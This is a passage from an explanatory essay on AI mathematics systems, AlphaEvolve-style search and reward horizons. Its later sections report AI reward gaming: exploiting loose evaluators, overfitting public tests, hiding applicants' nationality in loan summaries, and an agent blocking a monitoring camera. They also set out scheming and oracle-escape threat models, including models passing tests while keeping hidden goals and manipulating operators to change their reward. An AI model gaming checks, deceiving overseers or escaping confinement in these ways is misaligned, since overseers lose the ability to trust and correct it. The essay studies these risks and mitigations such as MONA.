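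OpenAI disclosed even less. According to The Decoder, it gave no details of the model's architecture, training data or the resources it used. Its claim to have used only general-purpose techniques is compatible with either a single chain of thought or a hundred chains and a program that picks the best.

The olympiad's judges couldn't determine whether an explicit search program was needed, because they saw only finished proofs. Luong and Lockhart note that the official review did not cover the system, its processes or the underlying model. The Express Tribune reports that 2025 was the first year in which the contest officially coordinated with AI developers. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a participant in the grading says that no formal rules governed how the developers took part. The coordinator also mentions worries about transparency, since a student's mark is published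 even if it is zero. A company could have withheld a poor score.

### Full marks in 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems, Celia and dots-note-3.0, had scored 42 out of 42 on the IMO problems. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to return solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO's organizers then graded them. If so, the scores would have the same standing as Google's in 2025, but the evidence is the companies' own statements, whereas Dolinar confirmed Google's score himself.

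Deedy Das, an American investor, also reported full marks for four other systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jurnalul (2026), a Romanian newspaper, notes that Das organized the test himself and that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the solutions. His result is weaker evidence because an AI grader can miss the same gap in a proof as the AI that wrote it.

These results are better evidence of how well the systems perform than of how they search. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), Xiaohongshu said that people could not give hints, edit answers or choose among several solutions from the same system. That restriction applies to people, so a program could still have generated many solutions and submitted the best. The companies have not published how many attempts or how much computation they used.

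### When sampling counts as search

Generating several proofs, checking them and keeping the best is a search over candidates, run by a program outside the network. Deep Think's parallel thinking may therefore be some form of outer search. Whether it vindicates Yudkowsky depends on how much it resembles AlphaZero's search, which judges unfinished lines of play and chooses which to continue. A program that only selects among finished proofs does not affect how the network writes them.

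An invented proof shows how large the difference can be. Suppose it takes 20 steps, and at each step the network has an even chance of choosing a continuation that works or one that leads nowhere. A program that could recognize a bad step immediately would try two continuations per step on average, or 40 in all. If the program could judge only complete proofs, and the network never corrected itself along the way, it would need

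2²⁰ = 1,048,576

attempts on average. AlphaProof falls between these extremes, because Lean rejects an invalid step at once but can't tell whether a valid one is useful. The network can only estimate that.

Sampling whole proofs therefore does little to help a model that chooses its steps badly. Unless Google ran an enormous number of attempts, the model must have done most of the choosing and discarding of steps within each attempt. Either it rarely took a wrong step, or it backtracked from its mistakes in the chain of thought. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), which presents an openly available model called SU-01, likewise lists searching over many possible solution paths and verifying intermediate claims among the things that olympiad problems require of a model.

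A thousand copies of a model running in parallel finish as quickly as one, so meeting the contest's time limit doesn't show how many attempts there were. Nobody has published a figure that would allow a comparison with AlphaProof's two to three days.

Selection also needs a reliable checker, which Lean provides and ordinary language doesn't. Suppose that one in ten of a model's proofs is correct. In a sample of 32, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one is. But if the checker accepts 90 per cent of correct proofs and 10 per cent of wrong ones, then

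correct and accepted: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

wrong and accepted: 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09

and only half of the accepted proofs are correct. Requiring each proof to pass two independent checks raises the share to 90 per cent (0.081 against 0.009). Two checks by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, however, because a model that misses a gap once may well miss it again.

Some systems also return the checker's objections to the model, which revises the proof and resubmits it. This verify-and-refine loop gives the outer program some influence over the content of the next attempt. The program in *Stellar Colosseum* worked similarly on the unit-distance problem. Such a loop is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind than selecting from finished proofs, but the program still has no numerical estimate of every position and no rule like AlphaZero's for dividing its effort among them.

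Systems that work in Lean still use explicit tree search. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which reinforcement learning trains a network to propose tactics, and a tree search expands them and backtracks when they fail. Lean makes this practical by giving the exact state of the proof after every step. DeepSeek's attempt at tree search on ordinary written reasoning failed partly because it had nothing comparable.

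### From contest problems to open ones

Research mathematics might need an explicit search program even if contests don't, since contest problems have known solutions and use a fairly fixed set of concepts. Hubert and colleagues think that extending AlphaProof to research would be especially hard, because mathematicians also build theories and invent new concepts.

The best evidence on whether an explicit search program was needed comes from the Erdős conjectures discussed earlier. OpenAI says no such program surrounded the model that disproved the unit-distance conjecture. In Huang's trials on the sum-product conjecture, seven of eight attempts succeeded. At that rate, two attempts include a correct proof about 98 per cent of the time, so selecting among attempts would hardly have mattered. The remaining doubt is whether a commercial model runs several chains of thought behind one answer,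 which an outside user can't see.

Success on an open problem doesn't always require much search. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports on a 2026 test in which paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-written proofs, counting a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair. The models were particularly good at finding obscure references in the literature. A forgotten lemma can give a hard problem a short proof, and a model that recalls the lemma benefits from a search that a mathematician did decades ago. Stronger models have appeared since, so the poor grade is a weak guide to what current systems can do, but recalling obscure results could also explain some of their successes.

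Yudkowsky correctly predicted how a machine would first reach medal standard, but he was probably wrong about what a language model needs for olympiad mathematics. He would be right about that too if OpenAI or Google had run a program that scored unfinished arguments and decided which to continue, and neither company has disclosed enough to rule that out. But AlphaProof's network needed less search as it improved, which suggests that they didn't need such a program.

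None of this shows whether such systems are dangerous. AlphaProof can only write lines of Lean, and each attempt ends when it finds a proof or disproof or uses up its budget, so it is as harmless as Yudkowsky expected a formal prover to be. The general language models that overtook it a year later produced equally harmless proofs, but the format of their answers, unlike AlphaProof's, doesn't show that they can consider only the theorem.

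## Algorithm discovery with language models and where the search takes place

Google and OpenAI have not disclosed whether a program outside the network directed the search for their olympiad proofs. The role of such a program is much clearer in systems that use language models to discover algorithms, because their developers have described it step by step and other researchers have built open versions of these systems that anyone can run.

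### A store of programs

Google DeepMind built FunSearch, an early system of this kind, in 2023. Its best-known results concern cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions in each dimension, where no three points lie on a line. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains, a language model wrote a "priority function", a short piece of code that scores every point in the grid. A fixed program then used the scores to build a cap set. FunSearch evolved the functions that did well, and eventually produced previously unknown cap sets. Because each result was a short program, the researchers could read it. They noticed symmetries in the solutions and restricted the search to solutions that had them.

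AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on a larger scale. FunSearch evolved one function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. The newer system can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples, according to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

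1. It takes one program to improve from its store, along with several others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions.
3. A language model proposes changes to specific lines.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the store with its score. Later rounds favour high-scoring programs but keep some variety.

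An invented example shows one cycle. The task is to fit five circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Program A puts equal circles on a 3 × 3 grid. Program B puts one circle in the middle and four of the same size in the corners. Their scores are:

A: 5 × 0.167 = 0.833

B: 5 × 0.207 = 1.036

AlphaEvolve picks B to improve and shows the model A as well. The model proposes letting the sizes differ, so that the corner circles grow until they touch each other and the middle one shrinks to fit the gap. The evaluator checks that no circles overlap or cross the edge, and adds up the radii:

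C: 4 × 0.25 + 0.104 = 1.104

C goes into the store, and later rounds will probably build on it. If the model had given the middle circle a radius of 0.11, the evaluator would have detected the overlap and rejected the program. The model therefore doesn't have to predict whether its change will work.

For harder problems, AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for a solution rather than state one. Each program receives the best packing so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Two searches therefore take place outside the language model, as AlphaEvolve searches for a good program and that program searches for a better packing. Calling a language model is slow, but a single call can produce a program that tries millions of packings. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to argue that hard problems may require new methods of search, and AlphaEvolve routinely produces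 such methods.

### Faster matrix multiplication and a disputed record

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve began with a standard optimization program and rewrote much of it over 15 successive changes, and the resulting program found the 48-multiplication method.

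The saving grows with size because the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix can themselves be matrices. Multiplying matrices with 4,096 rows and columns means using the method at six levels, since 4⁶ = 4,096, so the number of multiplications falls to

(48/49)⁶ = 0.88

of what Strassen's method needs, a saving of 12 per cent.

DeepMind called this the first improvement in 56 years, which is true only of methods that don't assume the matrix entries commute (xy = yx). Among methods that do, cp4space (2022) had already described a little-known one by Shmuel Winograd that takes 48 multiplications, and MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points to one from 1970 that takes 46. Complex numbers commute, so AlphaEvolve didn't set a record for a single pair of 4 × 4 matrices. But the older methods can't be used recursively on larger matrices, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote,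 because the entries are then matrices themselves, which generally don't commute.

In June 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed the need for complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets the next challenge, finding a method for complex matrices that uses 47 multiplications.

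### Data centres and 67 mathematical problems

AlphaEvolve also found a rule for distributing work among the machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the rule had been running for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. Another discovery cut the training time of Gemini, the model that AlphaEvolve uses, by 1 per cent. That is a small step towards the oracle Yudkowsky imagined, which would write its own code, though Google's staff chose the task and put the result to use.

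Google has since made AlphaEvolve a regular tool for designing its AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year. AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026 (update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

Novikov and colleagues tried the system on over 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. Many of the matched constructions are probably the best possible.

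In a larger test, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of them already solved (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). They report that it matched the best known results in most cases, improved on several and fell short in others. They conclude that it excels at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

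People contributed more to these results than the success rates suggest. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. In one experiment, the aim was to find a small Nikodym set, which is a set of points in a finite grid that contains, for every point of the grid, all the other points on some line through it. Without hints, AlphaEvolve's sets were much larger than the smallest known. When the researchers told it only that the smallest known size was possible, it improved immediately and eventually reached that size. The hint changed neither the evaluator nor the outer program, so the improvement must have come through the model's proposals.

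AlphaEvolve also exploited loose evaluators, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Some conditions have to hold at every point of a function, but a program can check only a finite number of points. Suppose that a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

equals zero at every one of those points and passes, although it drops to −1 between them. No part of the system needs to intend this. The model only has to write such a function once, perhaps by accident, and if it scores well, selection will keep it.

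### What the model and the loop each contribute

According to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), the developers of FunSearch tried and failed to find some of the same constructions with a conventional solver for logical constraints, with random changes to the code, and with a different language model. The proposals from FunSearch's own model were therefore much better than random ones, though it came nowhere near writing the winning function on its first attempt.

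How strong the model needs to be depends on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost roughly a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. On a fairly simple inequality, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published result for a few dollars. On Nikodym sets, it never reached the most elaborate constructions. Using only strong models sometimes worked worse than mixing in cheap ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

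It is harder to tell how much the evolutionary loop adds. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison. It tests three methods on three problems, all with the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, and 25,600 attempts per problem. One method made independent attempts and kept the best. Another used OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve. The third, the paper's own, also trained the model during the search. Each problem was to find a function that gives the tightest possible bound on some constant.

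| Method | Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| Training during the search | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| AlphaEvolve's best, with other models | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |

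Evolution did better than independent attempts on the two inequalities but worse on the overlap problem, where independent attempts even beat AlphaEvolve. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenEvolve, because its prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of room to finish its answer. The independent attempts also involved plenty of search, since the code from each could run for up to ten minutes.

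In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four open systems on mathematical problems and programming contests, with 100 rounds in each run. The final program was typically four to six changes away from the starting one, so most rounds contributed nothing to it. About 30 per cent of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

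Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and let a standard optimizer adjust only their numerical settings. With 24 evaluations per program, the optimizer matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases, so the later part of a run often did work that an ordinary tuning program could do. When the researchers gave the models the prompts behind 36 improvements again, the new programs were almost never identical to the originals but typically earned about 76 per cent of their score.

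For the programming contests, the researchers rescored each new best program on the contest's private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems, improving the public score without improving the program in general. This is a milder form of the problem with loose evaluators.

### Training the model during the search

In AlphaEvolve, the language model stays the same during a run, and only the store of programs improves. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also train the model on the one problem they want to solve, much as AlphaProof trained on variants of a single olympiad problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, makes 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds and updates the model after each round. It uses nearly the same rule as AlphaGo Zero's tree search to choose which earlier solutions to build on. The main difference is that Q is the best result reached from a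 solution rather than the average, because one excellent result is enough.

The training also favours the best attempt over good average performance. If R is an attempt's reward and β is a number that the program adjusts as it goes, then, leaving aside a penalty for drifting from the original model,

advantage = e^(βR) / (mean of e^(βR) over the group) − 1

Suppose four attempts receive rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2, and β is 2. Their advantages are −0.94, −0.94, −0.54 and +2.41. Under DeepSeek's formula, the third attempt would get +0.30 because its reward is above average. Here its advantage is negative because the fourth attempt did much better.

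A run costs about $500. In one contest to write fast code for graphics processors, the method's best program took 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry and 5,390 for the best of 25,600 independent attempts. But the method did worse than AlphaEvolve on the second inequality, and in another contest it did not beat the best human program.

*PACEvolve++* (2026) trains a different part of the system. One model, the advisor, learns by reinforcement learning to suggest hypotheses, judge whether they are new and select which changes to try. A stronger model then writes the code. In AlphaEvolve, rules written by people determine many of the choices that the advisor learns to make.

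### Where the planning is

Yudkowsky described a solver to Ngo as something that looks for an x for which score(result(x)) is high. AlphaEvolve divides this work. The language model suggests x, the evaluator computes the result and the score, and the outer program selects what to build on. The system runs each program to find out what it does, so it needs no model to predict consequences. This means that AlphaEvolve searches over candidates but doesn't quite do outcome-directed planning, and that it works only on things a computer can test. For this reason, Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments.

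For Yudkowsky and Soares, AlphaEvolve as a whole matters more than any one part. It invents ways to search and finds gaps between the score and what its users want, which is how they expect powerful optimization to behave. It also fits Yudkowsky's prediction that a mathematician built on a GPT-like network would need an outer framework. But it is poor evidence that reinforcement learning turns networks into planners, because its original models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, were not reasoning models, and each call to them produced only one proposal.

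The basic design fits even better with the view that a model's goals end with the task. Drexler wanted the systems that draft plans to be separate from those that choose among them, and AlphaEvolve separates the two. People define success, and they can read the winning program before they use it. The sceptics can accept the results too, since the model only has to make good guesses while a verifier rejects the bad ones. The short lines of descent that Pelleriti and colleagues found support the sceptics' view, because four to six useful changes don't require much foresight.

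These judgements depend on the division of labour. If a model runs the loop, as the advisor in *PACEvolve++* partly does, a network that people can't read makes decisions about the search that were previously made by readable rules. Bostrom's worry about a search that makes plans for its own work then becomes relevant, especially if the model also has a command line and could look for more computers. An advisor that can only choose among proposed changes to a program couldn't do that.

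If a model wrote the evaluator, humans would no longer define success. AlphaEvolve already allows language models to grade hard-to-measure qualities, such as simplicity, and Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap models among the loopholes that AlphaEvolve exploited. Choosing a good score is also a large part of the human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A model that took over this work could accidentally make a problem easier, and the rising score would look like progress.

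Training within the loop stores some of the search's results in the network itself. When AlphaEvolve exploits a loophole, the trick is in a program that somebody can read and delete, whereas TTT-Discover's training also makes the network more likely to use similar tricks in later attempts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues need the network for only one problem and can discard it afterwards, so this tendency need not carry over to other work. It would if a company kept the trained model and used it for other tasks.

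## What the training rewards, and how it compares with proposals for safe oracles

Whether a network's habits stay within its task depends partly on which results the training counts. If an episode has T steps with rewards r₁ to r_T, reinforcement learning adjusts the network to raise

J = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

A step is one token in a chain of thought, or one action for an agent that uses tools. On a mathematics problem with an automatic verifier, every reward is 0 except the last, which is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. J is then the probability that the verifier accepts the answer.

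The sum includes nothing that happens after step T. Suppose two versions of a model each solve 60 per cent of problems, and the second also leaves a file on the computer that would raise its success rate on the next problem to 90 per cent. Both have a J of 0.6, so training does not reward leaving the file. If training added up the reward from two episodes, the totals would be 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, and it would favour the second version.

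We can distinguish three horizons. The shortest is the next step. Training on text prediction has this horizon because it scores each prediction separately and then supplies the true next token, whatever the model predicted. The second is the episode. Under DeepSeek's method, the first token of a correct answer gets credit for a result that may come 100,000 tokens later. The third is everything after the episode, including what people do with the answer and what happens to the model.

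Researchers call an objective *myopic* if it counts only near-term results, but *How LLMs are and are not myopic* warns that the term can refer to several properties. The training objective for reasoning models counts distant results within an episode, but nothing after the episode ends. Several older proposals for safe oracles depend on this kind of boundary.

### Oracles that gain nothing from their readers

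Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assumed a worst case in which an oracle could be arbitrarily intelligent, would get its highest reward by escaping, and had at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. They then looked for rewards that would make the oracle useful without giving it a reason to choose such an answer.

Their first design is the *counterfactual oracle*. Somebody asks it for a number F, such as a company's profit next quarter, and it gives an answer o. Usually the oracle then shuts down with a reward of 0, and people read the answer only afterwards. Occasionally, at random, an *erasure* takes place. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real profit and scores the prediction. The reward is

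R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a score such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the reward is 0 whenever there are readers.

A small experiment with 26 invented companies illustrates the drawback of a counterfactual oracle. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, which is right only if nobody reads it, so its error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. An ordinary oracle, rewarded for accurate published predictions, would do best by predicting 10.5, because publishing that number would make the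 profit 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

The design suits only questions that a machine can score reliably. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, people have to run the trial whenever an erasure occurs. They also mustn't then ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would be predicting a world influenced by the second's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real answers.

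Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers they consider safe. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". The reward must cover only one answer at a time, or the oracle could gain by giving a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Two oracles can cause the same problem, because if each can send 5 bits, or 32 different messages, the pair can send 1,024. By this standard, an AIME answer, which has 1,000 possible values (just under 10 bits), is fairly safe, while a research proof is far too long.

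### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) ties the end of an episode to the opening of a door. The hypothetical agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn 0. The agent chooses actions to maximize only the current episode's rewards. It might be able to persuade the operator to do something outside, but its rewards would be final by then, so it would gain no reward from power in the outside world.

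The agent could still earn reward by convincing the operator that a wrong answer is right. Cohen and colleagues accept this risk because people can discover such a mistake later and try again, which they couldn't do after losing control of the world.

A harder problem is what the agent learns about its own reward. Two models of the world might fit all its experience equally well, one in which the reward is the number the operator types, and another in which it is the number in a certain memory cell, which somebody could change after leaving the room. An agent that planned with the second model would have a reason to trick the operator into getting that number changed, even though the sealed room is the same in both cases. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent won't necessarily behave safely just because a diagram of its incentives looks safe.

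To solve this, Cohen and colleagues penalize models of the world that use a lot of memory during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by β, a number below 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra units reduce the weight to 1/1,024 of what it would have been. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the current reward needs more memory than the true model does. From this they prove that, if the penalty is heavy enough, the agent will probably settle on harmless models in the long run.

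The proof covers only the agent's behavior in the long run. A later version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), offers only informal arguments about the agent's earlier behavior. The agent would also need an impossible amount of computing power.

### How training on checkable answers compares

| Design | What the answer or action can affect before the score | Main limitation |
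|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | No readers, since only unread answers earn anything | Predictions ignore their own effects |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Readers, through a choice from a short list | Can't give long answers |
| Boxed myopic agent (Cohen and colleagues) | The operator in the room | Needs impossible amounts of computing |
| Reasoning model training on mathematics | The checking program | People later read long answers freely |
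| Agent training with a browser and command line | Websites, other computers and people | The boundary comes after the actions |

Mathematics training with an automatic check comes close to Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition, which is that an oracle earns reward only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it. In effect, every training episode is an erasure, because a program scores the answer before anyone reads it. People's belief in an answer also can't make it correct, because the truth of a theorem doesn't depend on what people believe. People do read the finished model's answers, but those answers earn no reward.

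The match isn't exact, because Armstrong and O'Rourke require an automatic system that the oracle can't manipulate, and a verifier can have faults. An answer's effect on its readers also counts in training when developers add a reward for answers that people prefer, or when a company trains its next model on users' ratings.

An agent that browses and runs code for hours doesn't meet the condition at all. If its task is to get a broken website running again, it can email the hosting company, change settings on other machines or copy a solution from somebody's server. These actions happen before the final score and can raise it. Developers can put the agent in a closed environment, which serves as the sealed room. But a fault in that environment is like a door that opens before the episode ends, and OpenAI's agents found such a fault in July 2026.

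### When rewards leak between episodes

Even a short episode may not limit what training favours. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger and colleagues consider a system that recommends articles and is scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by learning what users like, or by changing the users, for instance into people whose clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change users *hidden* if the system behaves as though it weren't there. They warn that a change in the learning algorithm or the training regime can make the system start acting on it.

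The file that raises success on the next problem shows how this could happen. No single update rewards the model for leaving the file. But suppose a company trains ten copies of the model for a week, each on its own computer, and keeps the one with the best average score. If one copy always leaves such files and averages nearly 90 per cent, while the others average 60, the company will keep that copy and so reward an effect that carries over from one episode to the next.

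The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) has terms for this difference. The *intuitive episode* is the natural unit of training, such as one problem. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training pushes the model to get good results. Developers can make the two match by wiping the computer after each problem and by not selecting models on results that depend on earlier attempts. This is easy for written mathematics but harder for an agent that changes real websites, because nobody can reset those.

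### Why a bounded reward may not produce a bounded goal

The main objection to relying on the episode boundary is that, even if the boundary holds, a limit on what earns reward doesn't determine what the trained model pursues. Three goals could lead to the same correct proofs in training: giving the user what was asked for, making the verifier accept, and getting as many theorems proved as possible, forever. All three earn the same rewards, so the training can't distinguish them. They lead to different behavior only when the verifier has a fault or the model gets a chance to acquire more computers.

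Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed this objection in 2019. According to Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), they analysed how training can produce a "mesa-optimizer" that only appears to share its developers' aims. Heath adds that this worry was a motive for myopic training, as a partial countermeasure. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied is a harmless mesa-optimizer, but this is only mildly reassuring because the board was its whole environment.

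Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the trained network need not represent or seek reward. If he is right, a proof about what would maximize reward doesn't tell us what a network will do. But his argument also weakens a standard fear, that a capable system will seize control of its own reward. Armstrong and Cohen built their designs to prevent this. A model that has learned methods for proving theorems, rather than a desire for high scores, might have no use for the memory cell.

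Carlsmith suggests that a model could acquire a goal that extends beyond the episode either for reasons unrelated to its performance in training or because the goal makes it perform well. A model with the goal of gaining power later has a reason to score well now, so that people will keep it and use it. Carlsmith points out that a very wide variety of goals would give a model this reason, so high scores would not be evidence that its goals end with the task.

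One reply is that pursuing later goals usually lowers a model's score. If a model spends a tenth of its tokens on plans for the future and its success rate drops from 60 to 58 per cent, training will gradually remove the habit. This doesn't help against a goal that has no effect on the score until an opportunity arises. Another reply, which Carlsmith discusses, is adversarial training. Developers can create episodes in which the model could give up some of its score for a later advantage, and penalize it when it does. That should work against a goal the model pursues openly, but a model that recognizes the test can pass it and keep the goal.

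The objection is strong against the claim that bounded rewards guarantee bounded goals. It is much weaker as a prediction that models will develop unbounded goals, because bounded goals fit the training rewards just as well and none of these arguments establishes how likely unbounded goals are.

### Training one step at a time

A single reward at the end of a task gives a sparser and noisier signal for each step as tasks get longer, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks. Researchers have therefore put much of their effort into scoring the steps as well. But scoring steps doesn't shorten the horizon if the training still maximizes the sum of the scores. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind says that people usually mean this kind of training when they talk about "process supervision" of reasoning models.

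Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the horizon itself. Lindner and Rohin Shah were both on the team. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected rewards at all later steps

while MONA favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made before anyone sees the results. The agent still learns to do things that help later, but only when the overseer can see why they would.

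The first test used Gemini 1.5 Flash on programming problems. The model wrote test cases for a problem, then wrote a program that earned reward for passing them. Suppose easy tests score 0.8 and thorough ones 0.9, and the program then scores 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training favours the easy tests, which total 1.8 against 1.5, but MONA compares only the first-step scores of 0.8 and 0.9 and so favours the thorough ones. In the actual experiment, ordinary training likewise produced higher measured rewards, but MONA's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

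In the second test, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its scores rose above the limit for a model that didn't know the nationality. With MONA, the scores stopped at about that limit.

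The third test was a small grid, monitored by a camera, on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. By blocking the camera with a box, it could score twice. Heath reports that in the data Farquhar and colleagues released, an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and one trained with MONA never did. When Farquhar and colleagues tried horizons between one step and the whole episode, longer ones tended to improve performance but made cheating more common.

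These experiments support the idea that the horizon matters, since both methods used the same rewards in the two experiments with language models. The programming result is less clear than it looks, because MONA doesn't penalize easy tests if the overseer rates them as highly as thorough ones, as Filan pointed out to Lindner. Lindner replied that the model grading the tests probably rated thorough ones slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

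Approval has to depend on whether a step seems sensible to the overseer, not on what the step leads to. In one version of the loan test, a frozen copy of a model made the decision, and the approval was the resulting score. The hidden nationality reappeared in the summaries, because they now earned approval by influencing the frozen model.

Ngo had objected in 2020 that an overseer who imagines the future can also get it wrong. In Filan's retelling, an AI writes the opening paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves because the finished book would sell well, without realizing that it would be propaganda. Lindner grants that an agent could get high approval this way, but he thinks training is unlikely to find such a strategy, because its early steps would usually look odd and get less approval than ordinary good work. Filan remained sceptical. He suggested that an overseer might approve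 of setting up a company or a program to pursue some target without being able to foresee how it would reach it, and Lindner had no general answer to that.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognizes each test case and prints the expected result. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can detect single-step tricks more easily, if the steps are small enough to judge. Lindner gives the example of letting an agent work for an hour and asking whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

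An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Lindner still expects MONA to allow superhuman work, because judging a research proposal is easier than inventing one. Accepting this limitation would bring little benefit in mathematics, since a reliable verifier can check a strange proof as easily as a familiar one. It makes more sense for long real-world tasks, where a strange plan that scores well may be either a good new strategy or a way of exploiting the reward.

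In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems, which they considered too weak to do much harm. That reason is less convincing after the break-in at Hugging Face. But nobody has seriously tested the method on long tasks. Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them.

In a small independent follow-up, Heath studied the grid with the camera but replaced the perfect approval signal with one that a program had learned from examples, which is closer to what developers would have in practice. His best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with perfect approval. Heath attributes the failures to too little training, since his runs had at most 3,072 steps and the original ones about a million. An agent that seldom completes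 the task has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

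## Whether trained models keep to the task

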